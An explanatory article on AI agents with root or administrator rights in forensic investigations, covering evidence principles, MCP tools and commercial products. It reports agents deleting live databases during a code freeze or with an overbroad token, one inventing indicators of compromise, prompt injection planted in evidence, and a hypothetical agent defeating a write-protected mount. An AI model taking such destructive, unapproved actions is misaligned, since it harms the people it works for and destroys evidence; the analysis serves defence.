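# Privileged access for AI agents in digital forensic investigation and its controls

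## Background on forensic examination and privileged AI agents

Digital forensics is the identification, collection, preservation, analysis and presentation of digital evidence in a form that a court can accept. Police laboratories use it on seized phones and computers, and companies use it after break-ins, frauds and leaks. Much of the work is reading, and *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the field still depends on people sifting emails, chat logs and financial records by hand or with partial automation. The paper presents language models as a way to speed this up.

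Some laboratories now let language models run forensic tools as well as read text. A model used this way is an AI agent, meaning it carries out a task by choosing and running tools in a loop. The task comes from the examiner, the human analyst responsible for the forensic examination and its findings. Some forensic tools run only with privileged access, meaning system rights beyond an ordinary user's, such as root on Linux, raw access to a disk or remote control of other machines. An agent that runs those tools works with the same rights.

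### One laptop, from seizure to report

Suppose a company suspects a departing employee of copying customer records, and investigators take his laptop. The *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides such an investigation into four phases: collection, examination, analysis and reporting.

The investigators begin collection by photographing the screen and the cables before anyone touches the keyboard. They also open a chain of custody, the record of who held the evidence, when, and what they did to it. If the laptop is off, an examiner connects its drive to a forensic workstation through a write-blocker, a device or program that lets the workstation read the drive but not write to it. The examiner then makes an evidence image, a bit-for-bit copy of the whole drive.

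The image captures deleted data and remnants of older files that an ordinary file copy would miss. Deleting a file usually just marks its directory entry as deleted, and the content stays on the disk until something overwrites it. File systems also allocate space in fixed units, so a 7-kilobyte file in a 32-kilobyte unit leaves 25 kilobytes of slack, which may still hold pieces of older files.

To verify the copy, the examiner uses a hash, a fixed-length value that a program computes from data and that changes completely if a single bit changes. NIST's procedure hashes the original drive before imaging, then the image, then the original drive again. If the first two values match, the copy is exact, and if the first and third match, imaging did not change the drive. The examiner records the values on paper or on media that cannot be rewritten, locks the drive away, keeps one image as a master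 and does all further work on a duplicate, called the working copy. If the working copy is damaged, the examiner can make another from the master.

In the examination phase, the examiner extracts potentially relevant data from the working copy, such as deleted spreadsheets, browser history and the system's record of attached USB sticks. In the analysis phase, the examiner uses this data to answer the question that started the case. The report gives the answer and the steps that led to it.

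### What a matching hash proves

With a modern 256-bit function such as SHA-256, two different images would share a hash by accident about once in 2^256 comparisons. A match therefore means, for all practical purposes, that the working copy holds the same bits as the drive held when the examiner hashed it. (NIST's handbook dates from 2006 and still names the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, although NIST was already telling federal agencies to plan a move to stronger ones by 2010.)

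The match doesn't show what happened before the drive was hashed. If the employee doctored his files a week earlier, the hashes would still match. The match also doesn't show how to interpret the data. Suppose the laptop holds a customer list with a creation time of 9 May and a modification time of 2 May. Copying a file to a new system generally sets its creation time to the moment of copying and leaves its modification time unchanged, so someone probably copied the list onto the laptop on 9 May. An examiner or an agent that took "created 9 May" to mean "written on 9 May" would get the history wrong even if every hash matched. The laptop's clock may also have been wrong, or someone may have changed the times deliberately.

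The *ACPO Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence* (Williams, 2012), from the UK's former Association of Chief Police Officers, explains that indecent images of children on a computer do not by themselves establish possession, because the possessor must know that they are there. The examiner has to look for signs of knowledge in recently opened files, search terms and folder names, and check whether the computer had a password. Competent examiners can interpret this evidence differently. NIST's *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022) notes that two examiners may also find different subsets of the relevant information, because there are often several ways to search for it.

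For this reason, Williams wants a report to separate opinion from fact and to state the facts behind each opinion. The examiner's full notes go to the defence, which may commission its own examination to test the first examiner's actions and results.

### The principles of evidence handling

Williams's guide contains four principles, which in slightly shortened form are:

1. Investigators should do nothing that changes data on which a court may later rely.
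2. Anyone who finds it necessary to access original data must be competent to do so, and able to explain in evidence why it was relevant and what it did.
3. Investigators should keep an audit trail of every process they apply to the evidence, so that an independent third party can examine those processes and achieve the same result.
4. Whoever leads the investigation answers for compliance with the law and with these principles.

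A contributor to the early versions of the ACPO guide recalls in SCL's *Computer forensics and the ACPO guide* that the drafting group submitted its text to the association on 20 March 1998. Version 5, from March 2012, is still in use. The National Police Chiefs' Council replaced ACPO in 2015, but nothing has formally superseded the guide, according to the forensic firm Forensic Control (2026). The police's National Standards Assurance Board reviewed ACPO (2012) in March 2021 and deemed it current and relevant, "although dated". Horsman, in *ACPO principles for digital evidence*, asks whether principles that have gone so long without an update remain wholly valid.

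The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012). Its requirements for handling evidence are auditability, repeatability, reproducibility and justifiability. ISO/IEC closed a review of the standard in December 2023, and the 2012 edition remains the published one. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists the identical US edition as current. The standard's scope ends before the analysis of evidence, which is a large gap for AI agents because most of them work on analysis. Grance, Chevalier and colleagues (2006) do cover analysis in NIST's handbook, but as advice, and they tell readers to consult management and legal counsel before applying any of it.

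Williams wrote the principles for people, and the word "agents" in the first principle means persons acting for the police. A language model cannot testify, so under the second principle the examiner has to explain commands that he or she may not have chosen. Under the third principle, anyone can rerun a recorded command on the same image with the same version of the tool and compare the output, but the model's choice of that command and its interpretation of the output are harder to repeat. Hilgert, Jakobs and colleagues (2025), in *Chances and Challenges of the Model Context Protocol in Digital Forensics*, judge that even models which display their chain of thought fall short of the reproducibility and explainability that investigations need. They want the record to include the input data, the model version, the prompts and the generated outputs. Someone could edit such a record, so some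 designs use a hash chain, a log in which each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash.

### How an agent runs a forensic tool

A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the code around the model that gives it tools, runs them when the model requests it, limits them and records their use. Suppose the examiner wants to know which programs were running on the laptop when a colleague captured its memory. The harness sends the model the question and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a tool call, which is a request to run one tool with stated parameters. In this case, the call is to run the process listing of Volatility, a memory analysis framework, on a named capture file. The harness runs the command and returns the output to the model, which may then request another listing, follow up an odd process name or write its answer. Many such rounds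 can pass without a human seeing any of them, unless the harness is set to pause for human approval.

Developers used to write a separate connection for each tool. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which a model discovers and calls external tools. Hilgert and colleagues describe its three parts, the host, the client and the server. The host is the application in which the model works. It contains one or more clients, each connected to a single server. A server is a program that provides access to a particular resource, such as The Sleuth Kit, a collection of tools for examining file systems. Clients and servers exchange messages in the JSON-RPC format, over standard input and output if both run on one machine and over HTTP otherwise.

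A session opens with the client and server agreeing on a protocol version and on what each supports. The client can then request a list of the server's tools, each with a name and a description, and the model chooses among them according to the task. The client can also declare "roots", the files and directories that the server may access. A server may add or change tools while it is running, so the agent's tools may differ from those an examiner reviewed earlier the same day.

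MCP grants no system rights. A local tool normally runs with the rights of the operating system account that started the server or the harness. If the examiner starts the server as root, its tools also run as root unless the server's code gives up those rights. How the agent can use the account's rights depends on the tools the server offers. A typed tool, which is a function with fixed, checked parameters, might only list the deleted files in one image, while a general command line lets the agent do whatever the account can do.

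### Elevated rights on the workstation and on live machines

Much forensic analysis needs no special rights. The Sleuth Kit can list deleted files in an image, and Volatility can parse a memory capture, from an ordinary account with permission to read the file. But mounting an image, so that its folders appear on the workstation like those of an attached drive, usually requires administrator rights. So does reading a raw device, because the operating system otherwise limits a program to the files its user may open. Capturing memory also needs special rights, because it involves reading the data of every running process, often through a kernel driver. Querying live machines across a company requires an account that all of them accept, commonly as an administrator.

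An agent with these rights on the examiner's workstation puts that machine at more risk than the evidence. Running as root, the agent could mount the working copy as writable and change it, but a fresh hash would reveal the change, and the examiner could make a new copy from the master. The original is safe in its locker, and a hardware write-blocker protects it during imaging regardless of what the software does. A software write-blocker gives weaker protection because it runs on the workstation, where the agent has administrator rights. The workstation also holds images from other cases, stored passwords, and the notes and logs that the third principle requires, none of which can be restored from the master copy of one laptop.

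A live endpoint, a computer still running and in use, has no sealed original. The examiner may still have good reason to work on one, since memory is lost when the power goes off and a company may be unable to shut down a server. Williams's guide warns that capturing volatile data requires accessing the device, which will change it. The guide advises capturing memory first, because any other tool is likely to overwrite part of it. It also advises running tools from a USB stick and writing their output to the stick rather than the machine's own drive. NIST adds that nobody can validate a bit-for-bit image of an entire running device, because its files and memory change constantly. Even turning on event logging after an intrusion can alter evidence, and it can alert an intruder who is still there.

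On live machines, examiners therefore cannot always follow the first principle and must rely mainly on the second. Williams gives the example of a router. Logging in as an administrator may add data to it, but an examiner who has studied its logging beforehand can account for the traces. For the same reason, the guide recommends a scripted approach with a few basic, trusted tools whose footprint the examiner already knows. An agent that composes its commands as it goes works in nearly the opposite way. Every exploratory query leaves some trace on the machine, and nobody has profiled the sequence of queries in advance. The account that permits these queries may also permit many other actions, including those responders use to contain an incident, such as disconnecting a machine from the network or shutting it down.

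### Roles of the model and what it may do

Investigators can use AI in very different ways. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four roles of increasing autonomy. All four come after acquisition, when the original is already hashed and the model has a working copy. The right-hand column applies them to the employee's laptop.

| Role | What the model does | Example |
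|---|---|---|
| R1, command front-end | Translates the examiner's request into commands for existing tools and can relay the output | "Show me what he deleted in May" becomes a Sleuth Kit command |
| R2, triage and summary | Condenses large artefacts such as chat logs or file listings | Picks out the chats that mention customers |
| R3, interpretation | Reasons over content, for instance to link people or rebuild a timeline | Proposes that the list left on a USB stick on 9 May |
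| R4, autonomous agent | Plans and runs an analysis of many steps through tool calls, with limited oversight | Takes the question "did he copy the records?" and returns a draft finding |

Capability is separate from autonomy and covers whether the model can only read or can also write, delete, execute programs or reach the network. An autonomous agent must be able to call tools, but the permissions in a given deployment determine what those calls can do. A command front-end with a root shell can therefore do far more harm to a workstation than an autonomous agent with only a few typed, read-only tools.

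Breitinger and colleagues argue that a model's capabilities limit how severe an attack can be. They are concerned with suspects who plant text in the evidence to mislead or command the model, but the same limit applies to ordinary mistakes. A model with read-only access can draw a wrong conclusion. With write access it can also damage files on the workstation, and with execution rights it can run programs there. Network access can allow case data to leave the laboratory or a connection to alert the suspect, and using a working copy prevents neither.

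The bound limits what can happen to machines and data, but not how wrong a finding can be. Breitinger and colleagues put the greatest weight on the report, since everyone relies on it in the end. If a read-only model misdates the customer list and the examiner signs the report, the employee faces a false accusation even though the model never wrote to any disk. Even with tight permissions, the examiner still has to check the model's entire interpretation of the evidence.

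## How analysts report using agents

The SIFT Workstation is a free collection of forensic tools for Linux, maintained by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Rob T. Lee, who now leads research at SANS, built it in 2007. In *Introducing Protocol SIFT*, Lee describes connecting the workstation to Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent. Claude Code runs in the workstation's terminal and accesses more than 200 forensic tools through MCP.

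Lee wants to spare examiners from memorising commands. To read the master file table, a Windows disk's index of files, an examiner normally types a long command with exact paths and options. With Protocol SIFT, the examiner can instead ask in plain language for anything an intruder set up on 10 February to survive a restart. The agent then runs one tool on the file table and another on the registry, the Windows settings database, and compares the timestamps.

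The agent also had root access, according to the title of Lee's talk, *I Gave Claude Code R00t on the DFIR SIFT Workstation* (DFIR stands for digital forensics and incident response). SANS's download page, *SIFT Workstation*, publishes the default login and password and tells users to switch to root when they mount disk images. Unless the examiner changes that setup, an agent in the default account can get full control of the machine with one command. Most of the work Lee describes would run without root, since an examiner could mount the image first and then start the agent from an ordinary account.

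### One request on a memory image

Lee's worked example is a memory capture from a workstation that someone may have broken into. The examiner asks the agent to look for hidden processes and for command-and-control connections, the channels through which an intruder steers software on a victim's machine. The agent then works through these steps:

1. It identifies the right profile, which is Volatility's description of how a particular version of the operating system arranges its memory. Lee says he has done this by hand some 10,000 times and still gets it wrong.
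2. It runs two process listings in parallel. One, pslist, follows the operating system's own list of running processes. The other, psscan, searches the whole capture for anything that has the structure of a process record.
3. It compares the two. In the example, process 2500 appears in psscan but not in pslist. Malware can unlink itself from the system's list, so the mismatch suggests a hidden process.
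4. It checks the network listing and finds that process 2500 has an active connection to an outside address.
5. It runs malfind, which looks for injected code, on that process. Malfind flags several regions of memory, and the agent saves a copy of the process for later study.
6. It writes a report with timestamps, the tools' outputs and its reasoning.

The examiner checks the report against the raw output and decides whether the process is malicious. That decision takes some expertise, because a recently ended process can also show up in psscan alone, and malfind flags some legitimate programs that generate code as they run. The connection in step 4 makes an innocent explanation less likely, but an examiner who knew only that the two listings disagreed could not rule one out.

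Lee estimates that this work used to take 90 minutes and now takes 12, with the human still involved. He says the example shows what happens when everything works, which he admits is rare in incident response. He doesn't say how many captures he timed.

### The rule that tools produce the evidence

Language models sometimes state things that are false, and Lee calls fabricated evidence potentially career-ending. He therefore requires that the model direct the work but that the evidence come from deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input. The agent may run a program that extracts readable text from a file and then interpret the result, but it may not summarise the file's raw bytes itself. Lee calls this arrangement "high constraint", meaning that it leaves the model little freedom to interpret data on its own. Protocol SIFT also logs the model version, the prompt behind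 each action, the tool and its raw output.

The rule controls where the data come from, but the model can still misread them. In *find-evil*, Vobbili reports that Protocol SIFT invents indicators of compromise (traces such as addresses or file hashes that point to an intrusion) because the model skims tool outputs of 50,000 lines. He was promoting his own add-on, which uses a conventional program to extract the indicators so that the agent can check its findings against them. In his run on a compromised SANS image, the tools worked correctly, but the agent misread their output and concluded that there was no outside command-and-control connection. It later corrected itself.

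It is also unclear how reliably the rule constrains the agent. Lee writes that Protocol SIFT enforces it, but he describes giving the model its forensic procedures in instruction files. These are a prompt-based guardrail, which the model may fail to follow. An agent with a general command line could still print raw bytes and interpret them. Lee warns that the model sometimes guesses about unfamiliar file formats, and that examiners must compare its summary with the raw output.

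### The retry loop

Forensic commands often fail because of a wrong profile, a missing program or a damaged file. Lee added a stop hook, which he calls the "Ralph Wiggum Loop". This code in the harness runs when the agent is about to finish and can send it back to work. If Volatility returns an error, the model uses the message to assess whether the profile was wrong or the capture was cut short, then tries another command. The loop ends when the task is complete or the agent reports what is blocking it.

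Lee values this above speed, because an examiner needs to know what a search failed to cover. The loop retries commands that return an error, but it doesn't catch a command that runs successfully on the wrong file or whose output the model misreads. The agent also runs each retry as root, without a human choosing the command. Lee mentions no limit on the number of retries and no point at which a human has to approve the next one.

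### The 14-minute demonstration

In his stage demonstration, Lee typed "Find Evil!" and let the agent investigate a whole machine. It built a timeline, analysed the disk and memory, and searched for malware. According to a third-party summary of Lee's *SIFT* (2026), a talk to AI security practitioners, the run took 14 minutes and 27 seconds, with "100% accuracy". SANS also reports 14 minutes for his demonstration at the RSA Conference, a large security event.

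The accuracy figure comes from a single machine that Lee had compromised himself, so he could tell whether the agent found what he had planted. But he had also chosen the attack and had already spent more than 40 hours testing the system. The prompt presupposes that there is something to find, and a run on a compromised machine cannot show how often the agent would report an intrusion on a clean one.

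The speed-up depends on the human baseline, and accounts differ on it. SANS compares the run with one day of an analyst's work. Lee, describing another session, uses three days, and the third-party summary uses two to three. Assuming an eight-hour working day, the agent was about 33 times faster than an analyst on the one-day baseline and about 100 times faster on the three-day baseline. Neither Lee nor SANS reports timing an analyst on the same machine. SANS says its speed figures held up when practitioners checked them, but the checks it describes were of entries to its Find Evil! contest, held after the keynote.

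The 14 minutes also exclude the time an examiner needs to check the agent's report before signing it. According to SANS, people who saw the RSA demonstration accepted that the agent could run the tools but doubted that a responder could act on its findings.

### The classroom trial and the claim about courts

Lee also tried Protocol SIFT with more than 40 students in several SANS classes. He reports that two-thirds reached findings meaningfully faster. The other third struggled. He thinks this was because they had spent ten years or more learning commands and found it harder to describe what they were looking for. This is a teacher's informal account of his own tool. He gives no times and no comparison group, and he doesn't say whether the faster students' findings were correct.

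According to the subtitle of Lee's article, Protocol SIFT would "deliver court-admissible evidence", but Lee wrote in the article that it was not a finished product. SANS has since stated that nobody has validated Protocol SIFT for forensic soundness or for use in criminal or civil proceedings, and that it is not admissible in court. The SIFT download page repeats the warning and offers Protocol SIFT for use in a lab environment.

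SANS also describes the agent's job differently. It says in its statement that the AI coordinates tools and orders steps, while the investigator always validates, interprets and reports. In Lee's memory example, the agent interprets the mismatch between the two listings, decides to pursue process 2500 and writes the report. Of the four roles that Breitinger and colleagues distinguish, SANS's description is close to the command front-end, whereas Lee demonstrated the autonomous agent. A laboratory that adopted Protocol SIFT because of SANS's description would itself have to restrict the agent to the narrower role.

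In practice, Protocol SIFT may not stay separate from the standard workstation for long. SANS is installing its contest's two top-ranked agents on the SIFT Workstation, which people download roughly 60,000 times a year. All entrants had to build on Protocol SIFT, but SANS reports that these two mount evidence read-only and have typed tools instead of a command line.

### Agents that query live machines

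Velociraptor is an open-source program for investigating many live computers at once. Each computer runs a small client, and a central server sends it queries in Velociraptor's own language, VQL. Volunteers have written several MCP servers that let a model send those queries.

Connecting an agent to Velociraptor takes little work. In *Velociraptor MCP* (2025), the blogger kyjonin connected Claude's desktop program by adding the path of a small bridge script to the program's settings file. The installation instructions for a similar server, listed in Glama's *Velociraptor MCP*, include creating an account with the administrator role. The examiner can then ask for all network connections on a named machine and have the model look for suspicious processes.

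In the role model of Velociraptor (2020), an administrator is "all powerful" and can run any query on the server or reconfigure it. Even a lesser role that can write new collection routines for the clients is equivalent to domain administrator on the endpoints, because its holder could write a malicious routine and run it there. A volunteer project described in Glama's *Megaraptor MCP* offers three roles. A reader can only see existing results, an investigator can also collect new data, and an administrator has full access, which the instructions advise using with caution.

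The server's tools set a second limit. PolicyLayer's *Velociraptor MCP* counts 28 tools in one such server, 26 that only read data and two that can modify it. (PolicyLayer sells a gateway for controlling such tools, so it has a reason to stress those two.) Glama's *Velociraptor Forensic MCP Server* lists a tool that runs any VQL query the model writes. Giving an administrator account to a server with that tool would remove both limits. Even if the tools are read-only, an agent with command-line access to the examiner's computer might read the account's key from a file there and contact Velociraptor directly. An investigator account would limit the damage and still allow most collection.

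### Agents that work on collected data

Many deployments keep the agent away from live machines. Valhuntir, an open-source platform from AppliedIR, runs on the SIFT Workstation like Protocol SIFT but grants Claude Code less access. Its setup command installs a kernel-enforced sandbox and rules that block some of the agent's access to case data. Installation requires administrator rights, but these help protect the record of the investigation. According to AppliedIR's *Getting Started*, the platform needs them for a verification ledger based on HMACs, hashes that nobody can compute without a secret key.

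Timesketch, Google's open-source tool, arranges log records from many sources on one timeline. An investigation can involve hundreds of millions of records and take weeks. *Autonomous Timeline Analysis and Threat Hunting* (Kantchelian, van Dantzig and Kramer, 2025) presents an agent based on Google's Sec-Gemini model that searches these records for signs of a break-in without predefined attack signatures. Investigators inspect its findings in a separate panel. The agent needs no rights on the machines that produced the logs, because it works on logs already collected from them. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, claimed in July 2025 that the agent would "automatically perform the initial forensic investigation" (PYMNTS, *Google Adds Agentic AI Capabilities to Timesketch Cybersecurity Platform*). An agent that performs the initial investigation also influences which records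 a human examines next.

Police forces are more likely to encounter agents in commercial products. Computer Weekly's *AI tools offer 'near-real-time' analysis of data from seized mobile phones* describes two from Cellebrite, an Israeli company that sells phone extraction tools. One of them, Guardian Investigate, holds a case's data on a central cloud platform, where investigators from several agencies can work on it. It maps a phone's movements, flags two regular contacts who suddenly stop talking, and looks for contradictions between witness statements. It can also search the internet on its own for the owner of email addresses used in a phone's apps. That gives the agent a form of network access, and depending on how the search works, a suspect's email address may reach outside services.

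Genesis, the second product, offers similar functions to organisations that want to keep their data in-house. Forensic Focus' *Agentic AI For Digital Investigations* (2026), which introduces an interview with Cellebrite's Matt Goeckel, adds that Genesis can decode raw databases and help investigators stay within the scope of a warrant. Under Lee's rule, a deterministic tool would have to do the decoding. Withholding out-of-scope data from the model enforces a warrant's limits more reliably than telling the model to ignore it, but the introduction doesn't specify which Genesis does.

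The reported time savings come from Cellebrite and one of its customers, and neither claim comes with an independent measurement. Cellebrite claims that Genesis found evidence of a planned terrorist attack in Australia in three minutes, compared with two to three weeks for an analyst. The sheriff's office in Brazoria County, Texas, piloted Guardian Investigate on a device with 200,000 text messages. In a testimonial written for Cellebrite, the office claims that analysts produced intelligence packages in hours rather than months.

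Cellebrite also says that its tools keep a human in the loop and let analysts open the source behind each result. But it promotes them as letting investigators work on seized data without waiting for a forensic expert's report, so that human may be a detective who hasn't been trained to interpret, say, a file's creation time. Peter Sommer, a forensic expert who knows the products, told Computer Weekly that AI is good at sorting large amounts of data, but that someone must check its results by hand against the original data for them to stand up in court.

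### Reading the logs of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, autonomous AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its investigators used agents to analyze the complete log of the attacker's actions, which contained more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

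Hugging Face's security team first sent the logs to commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, although Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) mentions only one model and doesn't name it. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. They ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

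Protocol SIFT is exposed to both problems, because Claude Code normally sends what it reads to a hosted model. One reader of Lee's article asked about the risk of sharing clients' sensitive data with the model's provider. A refusal could also stop an examination partway through. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises responders not to assume their tools will work on real attack material. Hugging Face recommends having a vetted local model ready before an incident.

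Hugging Face describes only one limit on the agents, which is that it ran the model in-house. It doesn't state what rights they had, what tools they could call or how staff checked their conclusions. Reading a copy of a log requires no privileged access, so they may have had very little. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, the analysis had not established which model drove the attack. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the models were its own.

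### From feasibility to error rates

Lee's demonstration and Hugging Face's investigation show that an agent can choose suitable forensic tools, run them in a sensible order and produce a usable account within minutes or hours. In his abstract, Lee promised only that the audience would see the agent "actually work. Mostly." A single successful run is very little evidence of how often an agent fails, since an agent that got half of its cases wrong would still give a flawless demonstration half the time.

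Measuring an agent's error rate requires testing it on many cases with known answers and calculating its recall and precision on each. Recall is the share of relevant traces that the agent finds, and precision is the share of its reported traces that are correct. Of the developers and users described here, Kantchelian and colleagues come closest to this, with an evaluation on 100 real compromised systems. They report "high recall and precision" in their abstract but give no figures there, and their set, like Lee's demonstration, included no clean systems.

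Reports of time saved are even weaker evidence, because an agent that misses relevant material can also finish quickly. The three minutes Cellebrite reports in the Australian case is the time Genesis took to find one plan. To judge whether the search was reliable, an examiner would also need to know how many false leads it produced and which relevant messages it missed.

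## Incidents of agents running commands unsupervised

An examiner can correct an agent's wrong finding by repeating the analysis, as long as the evidence and the records of the first attempt survive. But a command the agent runs during the analysis can damage the evidence or the records, and some commands have effects outside the laboratory that nobody can undo. An ordinary command that nobody checked first can cause this harm, even without an attacker or a faulty tool.

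### Six accidental harms

| Harm | How an ordinary command causes it | What the examiner can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to the evidence | The agent runs a repair program on a damaged file system inside the image | The working copy, from the master |
| Overwriting earlier results | A retried command sends its output to the same file name | The lost output, if the log holds the earlier command and someone reruns it |
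| Running a suspect file | The agent starts a script from the evidence to see what it does | The workstation, by reinstalling it, but nothing that the script sent out |
| Alerting the suspect | The agent looks up a domain name from the malware, and the query reaches a server that the intruder runs | Nothing |
| Filling the disk | The agent extracts every deleted file from a large image, or unpacks an archive that expands enormously | The space, but not the log entries that programs failed to write in the meantime |
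| Disclosing case data | The harness sends each tool's output to a model on a provider's servers | Nothing |

Only some of these harms depend on administrator rights. A script from the evidence does far more damage if the agent runs it as root, because the script then also has root access. But an agent using an ordinary account can still overwrite its own results or alert a suspect.

Retries make overwriting more likely. When a command redirects its output to a file, the Linux shell normally empties that file before the command starts. If the agent repeats a search, redirects the output to the same file, and the second attempt fails immediately, the first result is already lost. Lee's retry loop would then make the agent try again, and the final output might not show that an earlier version existed.

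A full disk can also produce a wrong finding. Suppose the agent builds a timeline of the departing employee's laptop in date order, and the disk fills up when the timeline reaches 6 May. The incomplete file looks like a finished timeline, so an agent that ignored the error message could conclude that nothing happened on 9 May, the day the customer list arrived.

### A read-only mount that writes

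An agent can write to the evidence even when it has asked for read-only access. Suppose investigators cut the power to a Linux server and image its drive. The server uses ext4, a common Linux file system that records changes to its index structures in a reserved area of the disk, called a journal, before making them. If the power fails before ext4 has made all the changes, it "replays" the journal the next time someone mounts the disk, copying the recorded changes to their final places. The image of the server contains changes that have not yet been replayed.

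The examiner asks the agent which files a certain user kept. The agent, running as root, takes three steps:

1. It runs `losetup --show --partscan -f server.img`. This presents the image file as a loop device, a virtual disk, and finds the partitions on it.
2. It runs `mount -o ro /dev/loop0p2 /mnt/case`, where `ro` stands for read-only.
3. It lists the user's files.

All three commands succeed, and any attempt to edit a file under `/mnt/case` would fail. But according to the Linux kernel documentation's *ext4 General Information*, ext4 replays the journal, and so writes to the partition, even when mounted "read only". The loop device passes those writes to `server.img`, so the image's hash no longer matches the one the examiner recorded.

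The kernel developer Chinner (2024), in *Modification of block device by R/O mount*, explains that a read-only mount only stops users from changing the contents. The file system itself may still write to the device, and XFS, another Linux file system, behaves the same way. The write can destroy evidence as well as change the device's hash. If someone deleted a file just before the power failed, its old index entry may still be on the disk and show where its content is stored. Replaying the file system's journal would overwrite that entry.

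The agent's mistake was in step 1, where it used a command that creates a writable device. That command is among the examples in ManKier's *losetup*, an online manual page. Adding `--read-only` makes the device refuse all writes. For an image of a single partition, the agent could also have skipped step 1 and mounted the file directly. *RO mount of ext4 filesystem causes writes* (Greenslade, 2023) quotes in full a message in which the ext4 developer Theodore Ts'o explains that `mount` then creates a read-only loop device automatically. An examiner might regard these commands as interchangeable, even though they differ in whether the evidence can be altered.

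On a read-only device, ext4 can't replay the journal, so the mount fails unless the examiner uses the option `noload`, which skips the journal. This option also prevents the replay on a writable device, but other programs running as root could still write there, so the safest choice is to use `noload` on a read-only device. The file system then stays in the half-finished state in which the power cut left it, so a listing may be inconsistent. An examiner who needs the repaired state can replay the journal on a spare copy and record having done so.

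The kernel's refusal to mount a write-protected image is risky when an agent retries after errors. For years the kernel reported only that write access was unavailable and it could not proceed. Simon (2017), who "freaked out for a second" on seeing this message while restoring a backup, proposed adding "try mounting with noload". An agent that took the shorter message as a fault to fix might use root access to reattach the image as a writable device. The mount would then succeed, but without the write protection that had caused the refusal.

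Checking the hash afterwards can also mislead. Bauer (2024), who started the thread that Chinner answered, created a small ext4 image, attached it as a read-only loop device and mounted it read-only. The image file's hash stayed the same, but the loop device's hash changed. Chinner compared the two and found that a few fields had changed in the kernel's in-memory copy, probably with nothing written to disk. An examiner should therefore hash the image file. An agent that hashed the mounted device instead could report damage that never happened.

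An image file's modification time can also change when its contents do not. Greenslade had noticed that read-only mounts did this to his image files, and Ts'o wrote a patch that stopped the unnecessary write. On a kernel without the patch, an examiner could have an image whose hash still matches but whose modification time falls during the agent's session, and would have to explain the discrepancy.

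### Case data on a provider's servers

A read-only device does not prevent disclosure. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the harness sends it the output of every tool call, so the agent discloses data by reading it. An examiner who asks whom an employee contacted may expect the agent to check a few addresses. If the agent opens the whole mailbox instead, the provider receives messages from hundreds of people unconnected with the case, and perhaps the employee's letters to his lawyer. The agent selects these messages as it works, without anyone deciding to send them.

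Such a transfer also adds the provider to the chain of custody. Yin and colleagues judge that public cloud services often conflict with chain-of-custody requirements, and they call for offline models that run inside the laboratory. Paraben, which sells forensic software, calls connecting an AI tool directly to an investigation "a major security gamble", especially when the evidence includes login credentials or personal data. Neither source reports a provider leaking or misusing evidence. Even without a leak, though, the laboratory can't retrieve what it has sent or check for itself what happens to it.

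One method that Yin and colleagues describe reduces the data that leaves the laboratory. Working on seized phones, Kim and colleagues replaced names in the chats and masked phone numbers and email addresses. They then searched for keywords such as "drugs" and sent the commercial models only the matching messages, typically with 40 lines of conversation on either side. A single match still typically meant sending 81 lines, and people in a chat can often be recognised without their names. But a person set the selection rule in advance and can state it in a report.

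An autonomous agent is harder to fit into such a scheme because it chooses what to read next based on what it has just read, and it needs real file paths and network addresses to make its next tool call. The alternative is to run the model locally, as Hugging Face did when it investigated its own break-in. Yin and colleagues describe ForensicLLM, a local model built for forensics from an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. A laboratory that chooses a model of that size for confidentiality has to check that the model makes no more mistakes than the hosted one it replaces.

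### Deleted production databases

The best-known accidents with unsupervised commands come from software companies. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI agent from Replit, which offers a platform for building software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to rule out any changes to live systems, but the agent still had permission to change the database. Replit supplied both the agent and the platform, so it could have revoked that permission during the freeze.

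PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on 25 April 2026 that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's live database the previous afternoon. The agent had been working in the staging environment, a test system separate from the live one. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, it ran into a credential mismatch there and used a broadly scoped API token, a key that lets a program send commands to an online service. It used the token with curl, a standard program for web requests, to send a deletion request to Railway, the company's cloud provider.

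That one request deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds. Nobody had asked for a deletion. Whoever issued the token could have prevented it by limiting the token to staging, and Railway could have prevented it by requiring a confirmation. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Crane blamed these surrounding systems more than the model. He pointed out that Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, so deleting the volume removed both.

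Accounts of what PocketOS lost differ. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of customer data. Crane initially worked to rebuild records from payment data, calendars and emails. Railway later told Live Science, in *I violated every principle I was given*, that it had restored the data and keeps disaster backups in addition to those its customers can see. The summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists "significant data loss", but an AI system wrote it, and its date, 27 April, suggests it is based on early reports.

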